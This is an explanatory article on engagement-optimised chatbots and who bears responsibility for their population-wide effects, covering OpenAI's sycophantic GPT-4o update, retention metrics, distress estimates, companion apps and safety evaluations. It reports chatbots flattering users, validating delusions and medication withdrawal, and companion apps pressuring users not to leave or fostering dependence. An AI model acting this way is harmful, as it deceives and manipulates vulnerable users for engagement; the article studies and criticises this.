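# Engagement-optimised AI products and responsibility for their effects on society

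## What is engagement-optimised design, and what is an aggregate effect?

Engagement-optimised design means choosing between versions of a product by how much people use each one and how reliably they come back. Broadcasters and social media companies worked this way long before chatbots. A chatbot company can also adjust how its product talks, which people respond to strongly. An aggregate effect is an effect on a population, whether or not anyone could see it in a single conversation or a single user. When one company gives the same design to hundreds of millions of people, effects that are tiny or very rare for each user can still be large in total.

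### Measuring use

An engagement metric measures how much people use a product. Common ones are daily active users (how many different people open it on a given day) and session length. Another is retention, the share of users who come back after a given time. If 100 people install a recipe chatbot on a Monday and 40 of them open it the following Monday, its one-week retention is 40%.

Companies run A/B tests to find out what changes these numbers. They give random groups of users different versions of a product and compare what the groups do. An online shop might show half its visitors a green button and half a red one, then count the purchases. A chatbot company can do the same with two personalities. Because chance alone decides who gets which version, a clear difference between large groups almost certainly comes from the versions. But the comparison covers only what the company records,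 so two weeks of data on return visits can't show how a version affects users' friendships a year later.

OpenAI came to these methods fairly late. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the company began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, and that some employees wondered why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure, and in October 2025 an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

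### Flattery, friendship and reliance

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. After an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model, a user asked ChatGPT as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, in April 2025.

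A model is relationship-seeking when it invites the user to treat it as a friend or partner, for example by claiming to have feelings or showing personal interest. A chatbot does this when it greets someone after a day's absence with "I missed you". Relationship-seeking and sycophancy can occur separately. A model can act like a friend and still criticise the user bluntly, or flatter a user's business plan without showing affection.

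Emotional reliance is dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company to a degree that may harm the user's life or relationships. Talking to a chatbot after a bad day doesn't meet this definition, but repeatedly cancelling dinner with friends to talk to one probably does. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the similar example of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. Reliance is a condition of the user, so it can develop even if the model doesn't flatter them or claim to care about them.

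### Assistants and companions

A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a chatbot that its maker offers for almost any task, from drafting a letter to fixing code. A companion app, such as Replika, offers a chatbot that acts as a friend, partner or other character, and the user can often choose its looks and personality. In *All too human?*, the philosopher Shevlin uses "Social AI" for conversational systems whose primary purpose is to meet social needs. His term for the overlap, "Indirect Social AI", covers cases where people turn to a tutoring or coaching program, or a general assistant, for companionship that its makers did not set out to provide.

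Shevlin left ChatGPT outside Social AI proper because OpenAI neither developed nor marketed it as a friend, and because it could not hold enough of a long dialogue in memory to sustain a relationship. The memory limit has since loosened. OpenAI was working on better memory in the spring of 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and by that autumn customers could pick a "friendly" or "quirky" personality. The two kinds of product now differ mostly in the purpose their makers declare, which is a poor guide to how people will use them. Shevlin noticed early that this also means rules targeting companion apps may not cover an assistant that somebody has turned into a companion.

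Social use of AI is common, at least among young people. *Friend or Tool?* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) reports that 72% of US teenagers had tried AI companions and 52% used them regularly, citing Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's media.

### Coming back because it helps

People can return to a product because it is useful, as they do to a good dictionary, without being manipulated. OpenAI defends its interest in retention on these grounds. Its spokesperson told the Times that return visits show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", and the company calls its aim "healthy engagement". For many users this must be right, since a tool that people abandon after a week is probably not very useful.

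Retention doesn't show why people return. Suppose two people open a chatbot every evening, so each adds one to the count of daily users. One is studying for an accountancy exam and gets correct explanations. The other gets a stream of praise, and each session ends with a hint that the chatbot has noticed something special about them and will say more tomorrow.

A better test of a feature is whether it would still bring people back if the answers got worse. Flattery would, but more accurate explanations would not, because their appeal lies entirely in the answers. There is some evidence that a product's appeal and the quality of its answers can diverge. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites a July 2025 paper from the Oxford Internet Institute, which found that optimising language models for warmth made them less reliable.

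However, warmth is not inherently manipulative. A grieving person may want a kind reply more than a complete one, and Shevlin counts relief from loneliness among the real benefits of Social AI. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that they felt they had lost a friend. These complaints could be a sign of dependence, or they could be adults' accurate reports about something they valued. Retention figures are consistent with both readings. Choosing between them requires knowing the counterfactual, meaning what these people would have done or experienced without the product.

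### Three kinds of aggregate effect

Some aggregate effects are rare, grave harms that add up across a very large number of users. If a design badly hurts one user in 100,000, a trial with 1,000 participants will most likely include no victims, but the same design used by 800 million people will hurt 8,000. Each victim can be identified in principle, but it is difficult to find them and show what the product contributed.

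Other aggregate effects consist of a slight shift in very many people. One randomised trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), compared models tuned to seek a relationship with models tuned to avoid one. Participants who had the relationship-seeking version were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by an average of 5.83 percentage points, which is too small a change to notice in a friend.

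Small shifts matter more than they seem to, because they push people over thresholds. Take loneliness, and suppose that scores on some scale follow a bell curve and that people more than two standard deviations above the average are in serious trouble. That is 2.3% of the population. Now let a product raise everyone's score by a tenth of a standard deviation. The share above the line becomes 2.9%, about a quarter more than before. Among 800 million people that is nearly 4.8 million additional cases, and no one could say which of the people above the line would otherwise have been below it. (The numbers are invented to show the mechanism. A small shift in the other direction would spare as many people, more or less, and a chatbot that makes its users slightly less lonely would do just that.)

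The last kind arises only from the combination of different people's conversations. Suppose thousands of applicants ask the same chatbot to improve their cover letters. Each letter gets better, but they become so alike that employers can no longer learn anything from them. Or suppose a husband and wife each describe their quarrel to a chatbot, and it tells each of them that their feelings are entirely justified. A reviewer who read either conversation alone might find it supportive and harmless. To see the damage, one would have to study couples, job markets or towns instead of individual users.

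### How many people show signs of distress?

Rare, grave harm is the only kind of harm for which a company has published anything close to a count. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often through delusions) or mania (a state of abnormally high mood and energy). It also estimated that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.15% had conversations containing explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent.

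OpenAI published only the shares. Platformer, a technology newsletter, was among those that converted them into numbers of people, using the total of more than 800 million weekly users that OpenAI (2025) advertised at its developer conference that year. For example, 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000 people.

| Possible signs in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million | The same share of 1.2 billion |
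|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column is a projection that applies the 2025 shares to the newer user total in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT's default model. A later post on the same subject, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports the models' scores on safety tests but does not update the shares.

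The rows also cannot be added together, because OpenAI notes that some users show more than one type of sign. The 2025 total for all three types is between 1.2 million people, if the groups overlap completely, and just under 3 million, if they do not overlap.

OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare", and Platformer called the numbers "disturbingly large in absolute terms". Both descriptions fit. By OpenAI's estimate, only 0.01% of messages, or about one in 10,000, contain possible signs of psychosis or mania.

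### Why signs are not harms

For several reasons, the figure of 560,000 is not the number of people whom ChatGPT has driven into psychosis.

First, the 0.07% figure counts detections. OpenAI explains that a system sensitive enough to catch most real cases of something rare will also produce false alarms, and compares this to screening for an uncommon disease. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among a million people, the test will find 99 of the 100 who are sick, but will also flag 9,999 who are well. Similarly, a detector that wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 users would produce the 0.07% figure even if there were no real cases. The figure can also miss real cases, because the detector overlooks some people who are ill and others never mention their symptoms to a chatbot.

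The figure also covers only one week. The total for a year is somewhere between 560,000, if the same people show signs every week, and about 29 million, if they are different people each week. The weekly share alone is not enough to work out where in that range the total falls.

The largest gap is the lack of a background rate, meaning how often comparable people would show the same signs if they did not use the product. People had psychotic and manic episodes before there were chatbots, and with 800 million users, some will be having one in any given week. The relevant figure for harm is the excess over the background rate. If 0.05% of comparable people would show such signs anyway, the excess is 0.02%, or 160,000 people. If the background rate is 0.07%, there is no excess. If it is 0.1%, fewer users show signs than expected, perhaps because the chatbot helps, because people in acute episodes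 use it less, or because the detector misses many of them. OpenAI says that mental health symptoms are "universally present in human societies" but gives no background rate.

A suitable baseline is hard to find because clinics count diagnoses, whereas OpenAI counted signs in text. People who are lonely or unwell may also be more likely to seek out a chatbot, so the general population is a poor comparison group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking, but that lasting disposition indicates only how many people might be vulnerable, not how many have an episode in a particular week.

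Reports from clinics do not fill the gap either. In *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (Boles, 2026), John Torous, a psychiatrist who treats psychosis at a Harvard teaching hospital, says he expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. This is evidence against a large, sudden rise, at least in his clinic, but much weaker evidence against a small worldwide rise, which a single clinic could easily miss. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that at one large medical centre, 61% of the cases researchers classed as "AI psychosis" involved people in their first psychotic episode. Chatbots may help to bring on first episodes, or people who are falling ill for the first time, and do not yet recognise what is happening, may now tell a chatbot about it.

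Even a perfect background rate would not capture the added harm to people who would have fallen ill anyway. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion every night may make their episodes longer or more severe without increasing the number of people who fall ill. So 560,000 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the harm.

A company can therefore release a design that helps most of its users, harms some whom nobody could have identified in advance, and produces almost no replies that a reviewer would have blocked. Who should be responsible for the harm: the company, the people inside it who made each small decision, the regulators who allowed it, the users, or no one? Much the same question arose earlier over social media, in a dispute that led Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to settle in 2026.

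## How does a chatbot come to be tuned to keep people talking?

A company can end up with a flattering or clingy chatbot even if no one there wanted one. Developers train the model towards replies that people rate highly, release the version that people come back to most, and add features that make coming back easier. Each decision can be reasonable by itself and still push the product a little further towards pleasing people. At least one companion app company has also deliberately tuned its chatbot for retention, and its results give a rough idea of how much effect such tuning can have.

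### Learning from ratings

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program gives each one a score, called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's post-mortem on the failed GPT-4o update, lists some of what goes into the score for ChatGPT: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users like them.

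People supply many of these scores, directly or indirectly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the better of two answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It can then score far more answers than people could read. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score such answers higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training makes a model more sycophantic if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers the model could already give.

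Raters may also reinforce behaviour they did not mean to reward. According to *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimised for users' well-being, labels that reward affirmation teach a model to confuse sympathy with endorsement. Someone frightened by a false belief may need sympathy, but does not need a chatbot to confirm the belief.

However, ratings may get too much of the blame for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. Their measures of sycophancy included how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user pushed back and how often it took the user's side on politics or philosophy. After supervised fine-tuning, but before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference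 training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

These are small models, and the findings may not carry over to ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trains on feedback from live users. The findings are also consistent with the mathematical result, which predicts an increase only under a certain condition. But they matter for responsibility. If much of the flattery comes from the example answers, then, as Yang and colleagues point out, it is due more to the developers who chose the examples than to the public's taste.

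### How a small change of weight can favour flattery

A company has to combine its reward signals somehow, and a lot depends on how much each one counts. Take a simple rule (all the numbers here are invented):

reward = quality + *w* × approval

Here *w* is the weight on users' approval. In this example, someone shows the chatbot a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 1.0 for quality and 0.60 for approval, because some people dislike hearing it. A flattering reply scores 0.7 for quality and 0.80 for approval.

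| Weight on approval (*w*) | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | Honesty |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.50 | Honesty |
| 1.5 | 1.90 | 1.90 | Neither |
| 2 | 2.20 | 2.30 | Flattery |

The flattering reply scores 0.3 lower on quality and 0.2 higher on approval, so it gets the higher total score once *w* exceeds 0.3 ÷ 0.2, or 1.5. An engineer might raise *w* from 1 to 2 without thinking about flattery, perhaps having noticed that approval is informative because people tend to reject wrong answers. The change may even help on most prompts. If someone asks for code, the best answer and the most popular one are usually the same, so the average score can rise while the advice on business plans gets worse.

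The flattering reply can also score higher while *w* stays at 1, if adding new signals reduces the weight on quality. If that weight is halved, the honest reply scores 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10 and the flattering one scores 0.35 + 0.80 = 1.15. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for what went wrong in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024, each combining smaller changes that staff had tested separately. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, and added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial individually, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened "our primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

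The new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, including those of its behaviour, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Among the company's expert testers, who spend time chatting with each new model, some worried about its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the favourable test results, and it launched the model because of the positive signals from users. A week later, the company wrote that this "was the wrong call".

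The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies users reported. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

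OpenAI's staff gave slightly different explanations in public. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Three months later OpenAI still hadn't published the technical details of its fixes, according to a brief from Georgetown Law. Georgetown Law also asked who had authorised the release, a decision the post-mortem attributes only to "we".

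### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries drew partly on executives speaking on the record and partly on employees who feared for their jobs. They report that engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of the version that won the A/B test, which staff called "HH", and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's post-mortem lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but does not mention return rates in this case.

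A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that the team had found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and too quick to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". Both accounts could be true if OpenAI means that no one had asked the testers to look for it. But if the employees are right, some people at OpenAI had identified the problem by name before the launch, and didn't just have a vague feeling that something was off.

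OpenAI could have had a test for it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI was working on one.

The rollback also left some of the flattery in place. It returned hundreds of millions of people to a version from late March, which staff called "GG" and OpenAI described as having "more balanced responses". GG was less flattering than HH, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", and the Times counts GG among those updates. Restoring an older version would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

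The return rate mattered again that autumn, after OpenAI had made the less validating GPT-5 its default model. According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to the memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users. A target like this gives every team a reason to prefer whatever brings people back, even without an instruction to make the chatbot flatter them.

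Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, was among the OpenAI employees who thought in 2020 that letting Replika use the company's technology was risky. She told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back presented risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

### Features around the model

A chatbot that ends its answer with an offer gives the user something to reply to. The offer may be useful, as when the chatbot has written a recipe and proposes a shopping list. It also lengthens the session, so a chatbot that makes such offers will score better in an A/B test that counts messages, whether or not users needed them. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which draws on focus groups about using language models for emotional support, connects these offers with sycophancy, describing how the chatbot reflects the user's view,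 affirms it and then invites more. One participant warned the others about "all of these hacks that they're using to drive engagement". Participants who recognised overt sycophancy still felt its pull.

Memory makes a chatbot more useful, because people don't have to repeat what they have already told it. It also makes switching to a competitor harder, because the new chatbot starts with no information about them. OpenAI says that memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. Notifications reach people who have closed the app, so they directly affect the return rate.

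A voice can make a chatbot seem more like a person. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside testers who tried ChatGPT's advanced voice mode in 2024 thanked the chatbot more often, and some told it "I'll miss you" at the end. A later study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found, to the researchers' surprise, that voice made no difference to how users fared.

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), many of the users whose comments the researchers analysed called sycophancy a business decision to keep people engaged, and one compared it to the features of social networks. Others blamed users, saying the model only mirrors them. These opinions are poor evidence of what companies intended. But flattery can also drive people away, because some users who noticed it stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it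 only for practical tasks.

### Tuning for retention on purpose

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, published an unusually open account of tuning for engagement in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took GPT-J, a model that was small even for 2023, and trained it further on novels. It wrote four possible replies to each message, and a second, smaller model picked the one to send. Only the second model was trained to hold people's attention. It learned from past conversations on the app which replies people go on to answer and which they ask the chatbot to rewrite.

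The researchers compared three such pickers with the same chatbot without a picker, each on its own group of new users, for 30 days.

| What the picker looked for | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A reply the user will answer | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| A reply the user won't ask to have rewritten | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

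The percentages are relative. If 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best picker would have kept 13. That is a large gain for a business, and Chai got it without changing the chatbot itself.

The first two rows show that picking replies that people answer made conversations much longer, but picking replies that people didn't reject raised retention twice as much. This gives some support to the companies' claim that people return to a product because it is good. But Irvine and colleagues assumed that captivating replies were the goal, and they did not measure how users' lives went.

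*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six popular companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and counted those that pressed the user to stay, for example by inducing guilt ("You're leaving already?"), hinting at something still to come, or ignoring the goodbye.

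| App | Showed ads | Goodbyes met with pressure to stay |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

The researchers' average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. They take Flourish's rate of zero as a sign that a company's aims shape how its chatbot behaves. They may be right, but one app is weak evidence, and Chai, which has a history of tuning for retention, had the lowest rate of the other five. The audit also doesn't show whether anyone designed these lines. A model trained on many love stories might produce "please don't leave" without a product team designing it to.

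The lines keep people talking, at least for a minute or two. In one experiment, 1,161 paid participants talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. After a neutral answer, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. After a teaser ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"), they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The widely repeated figure of "up to 14×" applies only to the number of messages, which was near zero after a neutral answer. Time spent rose about sixfold. The other tactics worked less well, but even a chatbot that pretended to grab the user by the arm kept people for 63 seconds.

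De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity explained part of the teaser's success and anger explained some of the extra messages, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of the continued chats that the researchers read, three quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, as they would have with a person.

In a further experiment, people imagined getting one of these answers and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral answer scored 46, the grab by the arm 74, and "I exist solely for you" 70. The teaser scored 43, statistically no different from the neutral answer. A company that A/B tested these lines would therefore probably drop the needy ones and keep the teaser, which kept people talking longest without measurably increasing how likely they said they were to quit. It is unknown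 whether teasers also bring people back a week later, because the participants had not used the chatbot before and used it only once.

### What each business model rewards

A subscriber pays the same whether they send ten messages a month or a thousand, while the provider pays for the computing power each message uses. In principle, the most profitable subscribers are those who rarely write, but people cancel subscriptions they don't use. The provider therefore has a reason to encourage regular use, but little reason to encourage long sessions.

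Advertising changes this, because each further answer is another place for an ad. Suppose an answer costs 0.2 cents to produce. If the ad below it earns 0.5 cents, more talk means more profit, and if the ad earns 0.1 cents, more talk means a bigger loss. (These figures are invented too.)

OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026 to people on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US. More than 100,000 advertisers had used the system by late October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports only 20,000 in late August. OpenAI puts the number of countries with ads at 89, and The Information puts it at 83. OpenAI is also testing "Sponsored Agents", advertisers' chatbots that people can talk to after clicking an ad, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*.

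Ads still bring in a small part of OpenAI's revenue. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put ad revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the jump may be seasonal. OpenAI expected about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026, so even the holiday rate is under a tenth of that, although an annualized rate and a year's total aren't strictly comparable.

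In January 2026, before the first ads appeared, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out principles for them, including "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This promise doesn't cover daily active users, so a company could keep it while pursuing a goal like the one in the October memo. OpenAI also said that ads would not appear near topics such as health, mental health and politics. If it does this, it earns no ad money directly from a conversation with someone in distress, though it may still gain from that person using ChatGPT every day.

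Critics want companies to do more than make promises, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* calls for regular independent audits and a strict separation between staff who optimise ads and staff who shape the model's behaviour. AI News' *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private* reports that Anthropic has said its chatbot Claude will stay free of ads. Having no ads removes one incentive to prolong conversations, but a company that depends on subscriptions still needs people to come back.

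Companies that make companion apps have the strongest incentive to keep people talking, because conversation is their product. Someone using an assistant to fill in a tax form can stop when the form is done, but someone who wants company has no obvious point at which to stop, and the company can hardly tell a longer conversation from a better one. Most of these apps sell subscriptions or extras, and some also show ads, but the type of revenue doesn't predict an app's behaviour very well. In the audit, Chai, which showed ads, pressed users to stay less often than Replika, which didn't show them.

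Assistants may be moving in the same direction. A leaked OpenAI strategy paper from early 2025 described a "super assistant" that would compete with human interaction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

### Reasons for a company to hold back

Each message costs money to answer, and OpenAI's terms reflect this by letting people on the free plan turn off ads if they accept fewer free messages a day. For users who bring in little or no revenue, a short, useful answer is the cheapest way to keep them satisfied. This is a good reason to doubt that companies tune assistants for the longest possible conversations, but a weaker reason to doubt that they tune them for frequent ones.

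Users can also leave a product they dislike. OpenAI's most vocal users disliked HH at once, and the company withdrew it within days. In the experiments, the needy goodbyes made people want to quit the app. But competition discourages only what users notice and dislike. The people in the A/B test had liked HH, and the teaser provoked no backlash. Rivals can attract users with charm as well as with accuracy, and according to the employees, competitive pressure led to the Code Orange. The appeal of relationship-seeking models can fade over weeks of use, which may correct some of this, but a short A/B test would miss the fading.

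The companies say they aim to be useful, and their conduct partly supports this. OpenAI released GPT-5 even though the model was less validating, but brought back a friendlier option two months later. After the April failure, OpenAI also promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". To keep that promise, it needs tests that can detect such problems before launch.

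## What do companies' safety checks cover, and what do they miss?

Critics say that AI companies' safety work checks how chatbots behave in individual conversations but misses harm across a population. The evidence mostly supports them on launches at OpenAI, where the tests that can stop a new model assess its replies or its dangerous abilities. Companies look more broadly after launch. OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of distress, and Anthropic has searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ways the chatbot might mislead people or take over their decisions. But counting troubling conversations is only the easier part of measuring harm to a population.

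### Single replies

In 2025, OpenAI ran safety tests on new models in addition to the automated tests, expert testing and A/B test that failed to stop the GPT-4o update. These safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It measured deception and hallucination (making things up) mainly to track progress. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch process.

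Safety tests designed around malicious users are poorly suited to detecting flattery. In these tests, the model passes by refusing requests the company doesn't want it to fulfil, such as help with a cyberattack. A user who wants to hear that their novel is brilliant isn't asking for anything forbidden, and will probably prefer a flattering reply to a better one.

OpenAI has since widened its tests. In May 2025 it promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and in October it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Its written rules for model behaviour had discouraged sycophancy even before the failed update, so the rule did little without a test to back it. OpenAI acknowledged in the public version of those rules, the *Model Spec* (2025), that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" them.

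Outside researchers have built similar tests. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked 26 models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, against a code of conduct they wrote with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff. Under the code, a chatbot should make clear that it is an AI when someone seems to take it for a person. It should not flatter people unprompted, offer itself as a replacement for human company, or use hooks to prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for.

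The researchers collected 969 opening messages that could lead models to break these rules. About a third were real messages to ChatGPT, and language models produced the rest by rewriting real ones. Each model answered every message once, and another model judged whether the reply broke each relevant rule, for a total of 3,147 checks per model.

In April 2026 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, failed 27.2% of the checks. By September the best was xAI's Grok-4.7, which failed 13.8%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 19.2%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. The researchers chose messages that provoke failures, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. But they show that companies can change this sort of behaviour within months.

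But progress has been uneven. Across all 26 models, replies failed 63% of the checks on admitting to being an AI and 63% of the checks on not replacing human relationships. Letting models reason longer before answering made no difference.

The code also reflects value judgements, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A chatbot that breaks a rule has behaved in a way that earlier research links to risk, but it has not necessarily hurt anyone. Attorneys involved in lawsuits over chatbots gave some of the advice behind the code. An adult may also sensibly decide that they like a chatbot that makes small talk.

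### Whole conversations

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests of language models score one turn at a time, and argues that safety tests should look for patterns across conversations. In an example similar to the paper's, one supportive reply to a lonely person may be just right, but fifty may help that person to withdraw from their friends.

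Huang and colleagues compared how often models break rules in multi-turn conversations and in replies to a single opening message. They gathered 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply had been fine but a later one had broken a rule, and had 16 models write their own replies at each turn. Grok-4.7 broke at least one rule in 39% of these conversations, compared with 32% in the test of opening messages. All 15 models tested on both did worse on the conversations.

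This is weaker evidence of deterioration than it seems, because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of breaking a rule, 27% of conversations with three replies would contain a violation, even if the model's behaviour never changed. The researchers had also picked conversations in which trouble started late.

Models that ranked high on single replies mostly ranked high in conversations too, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean an identical order). A single-reply test is therefore a reasonable guide to which models behave better, but can be badly wrong about a particular model. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth place on single replies to 11th in conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th. This was mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech much more often in the longer exchanges, which a company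 relying on the single-reply test would have missed.

Five turns is still a short conversation, and Nguyen and colleagues studied longer ones that adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated to research. After excluding role-played stories, they had 114 transcripts from 110 people. They looked for 14 behaviours that can indicate emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's independence. At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' turns, so a random check of users' messages would mostly find ordinary chat.

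Visible signs of harm, such as damage to other relationships, appeared in 12 of the conversations (10.5%). Overreliance did not necessarily come with harm, and the combination of behaviours mattered more than any single one. The sample consists of volunteers who already used companion apps, so the percentages can't be applied to chatbot users in general. Freely available language models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up. It therefore seems feasible for companies to monitor for overreliance automatically, although the researchers had few examples of some behaviours.

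### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of monitoring to 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The team, led by Anthropic researchers, looked for "situational disempowerment", which they define as having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not really one's own, or acting against one's own values.

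A transcript rarely shows a person's true values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated each of three kinds of distortion on a scale from none to severe.

| Distortion of | What happens in the conversation | What counts as severe | Conversations with signs that harm had followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot may lead the user to false beliefs | It confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.048% |
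| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | The user does so systematically | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves personal decisions to the chatbot | The user does so for many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. In a comparison with human raters, over 95% of its ratings were within one step of theirs. That is accurate enough for rough estimates, but a one-step error can mean rating a severe case as moderate, or the reverse.

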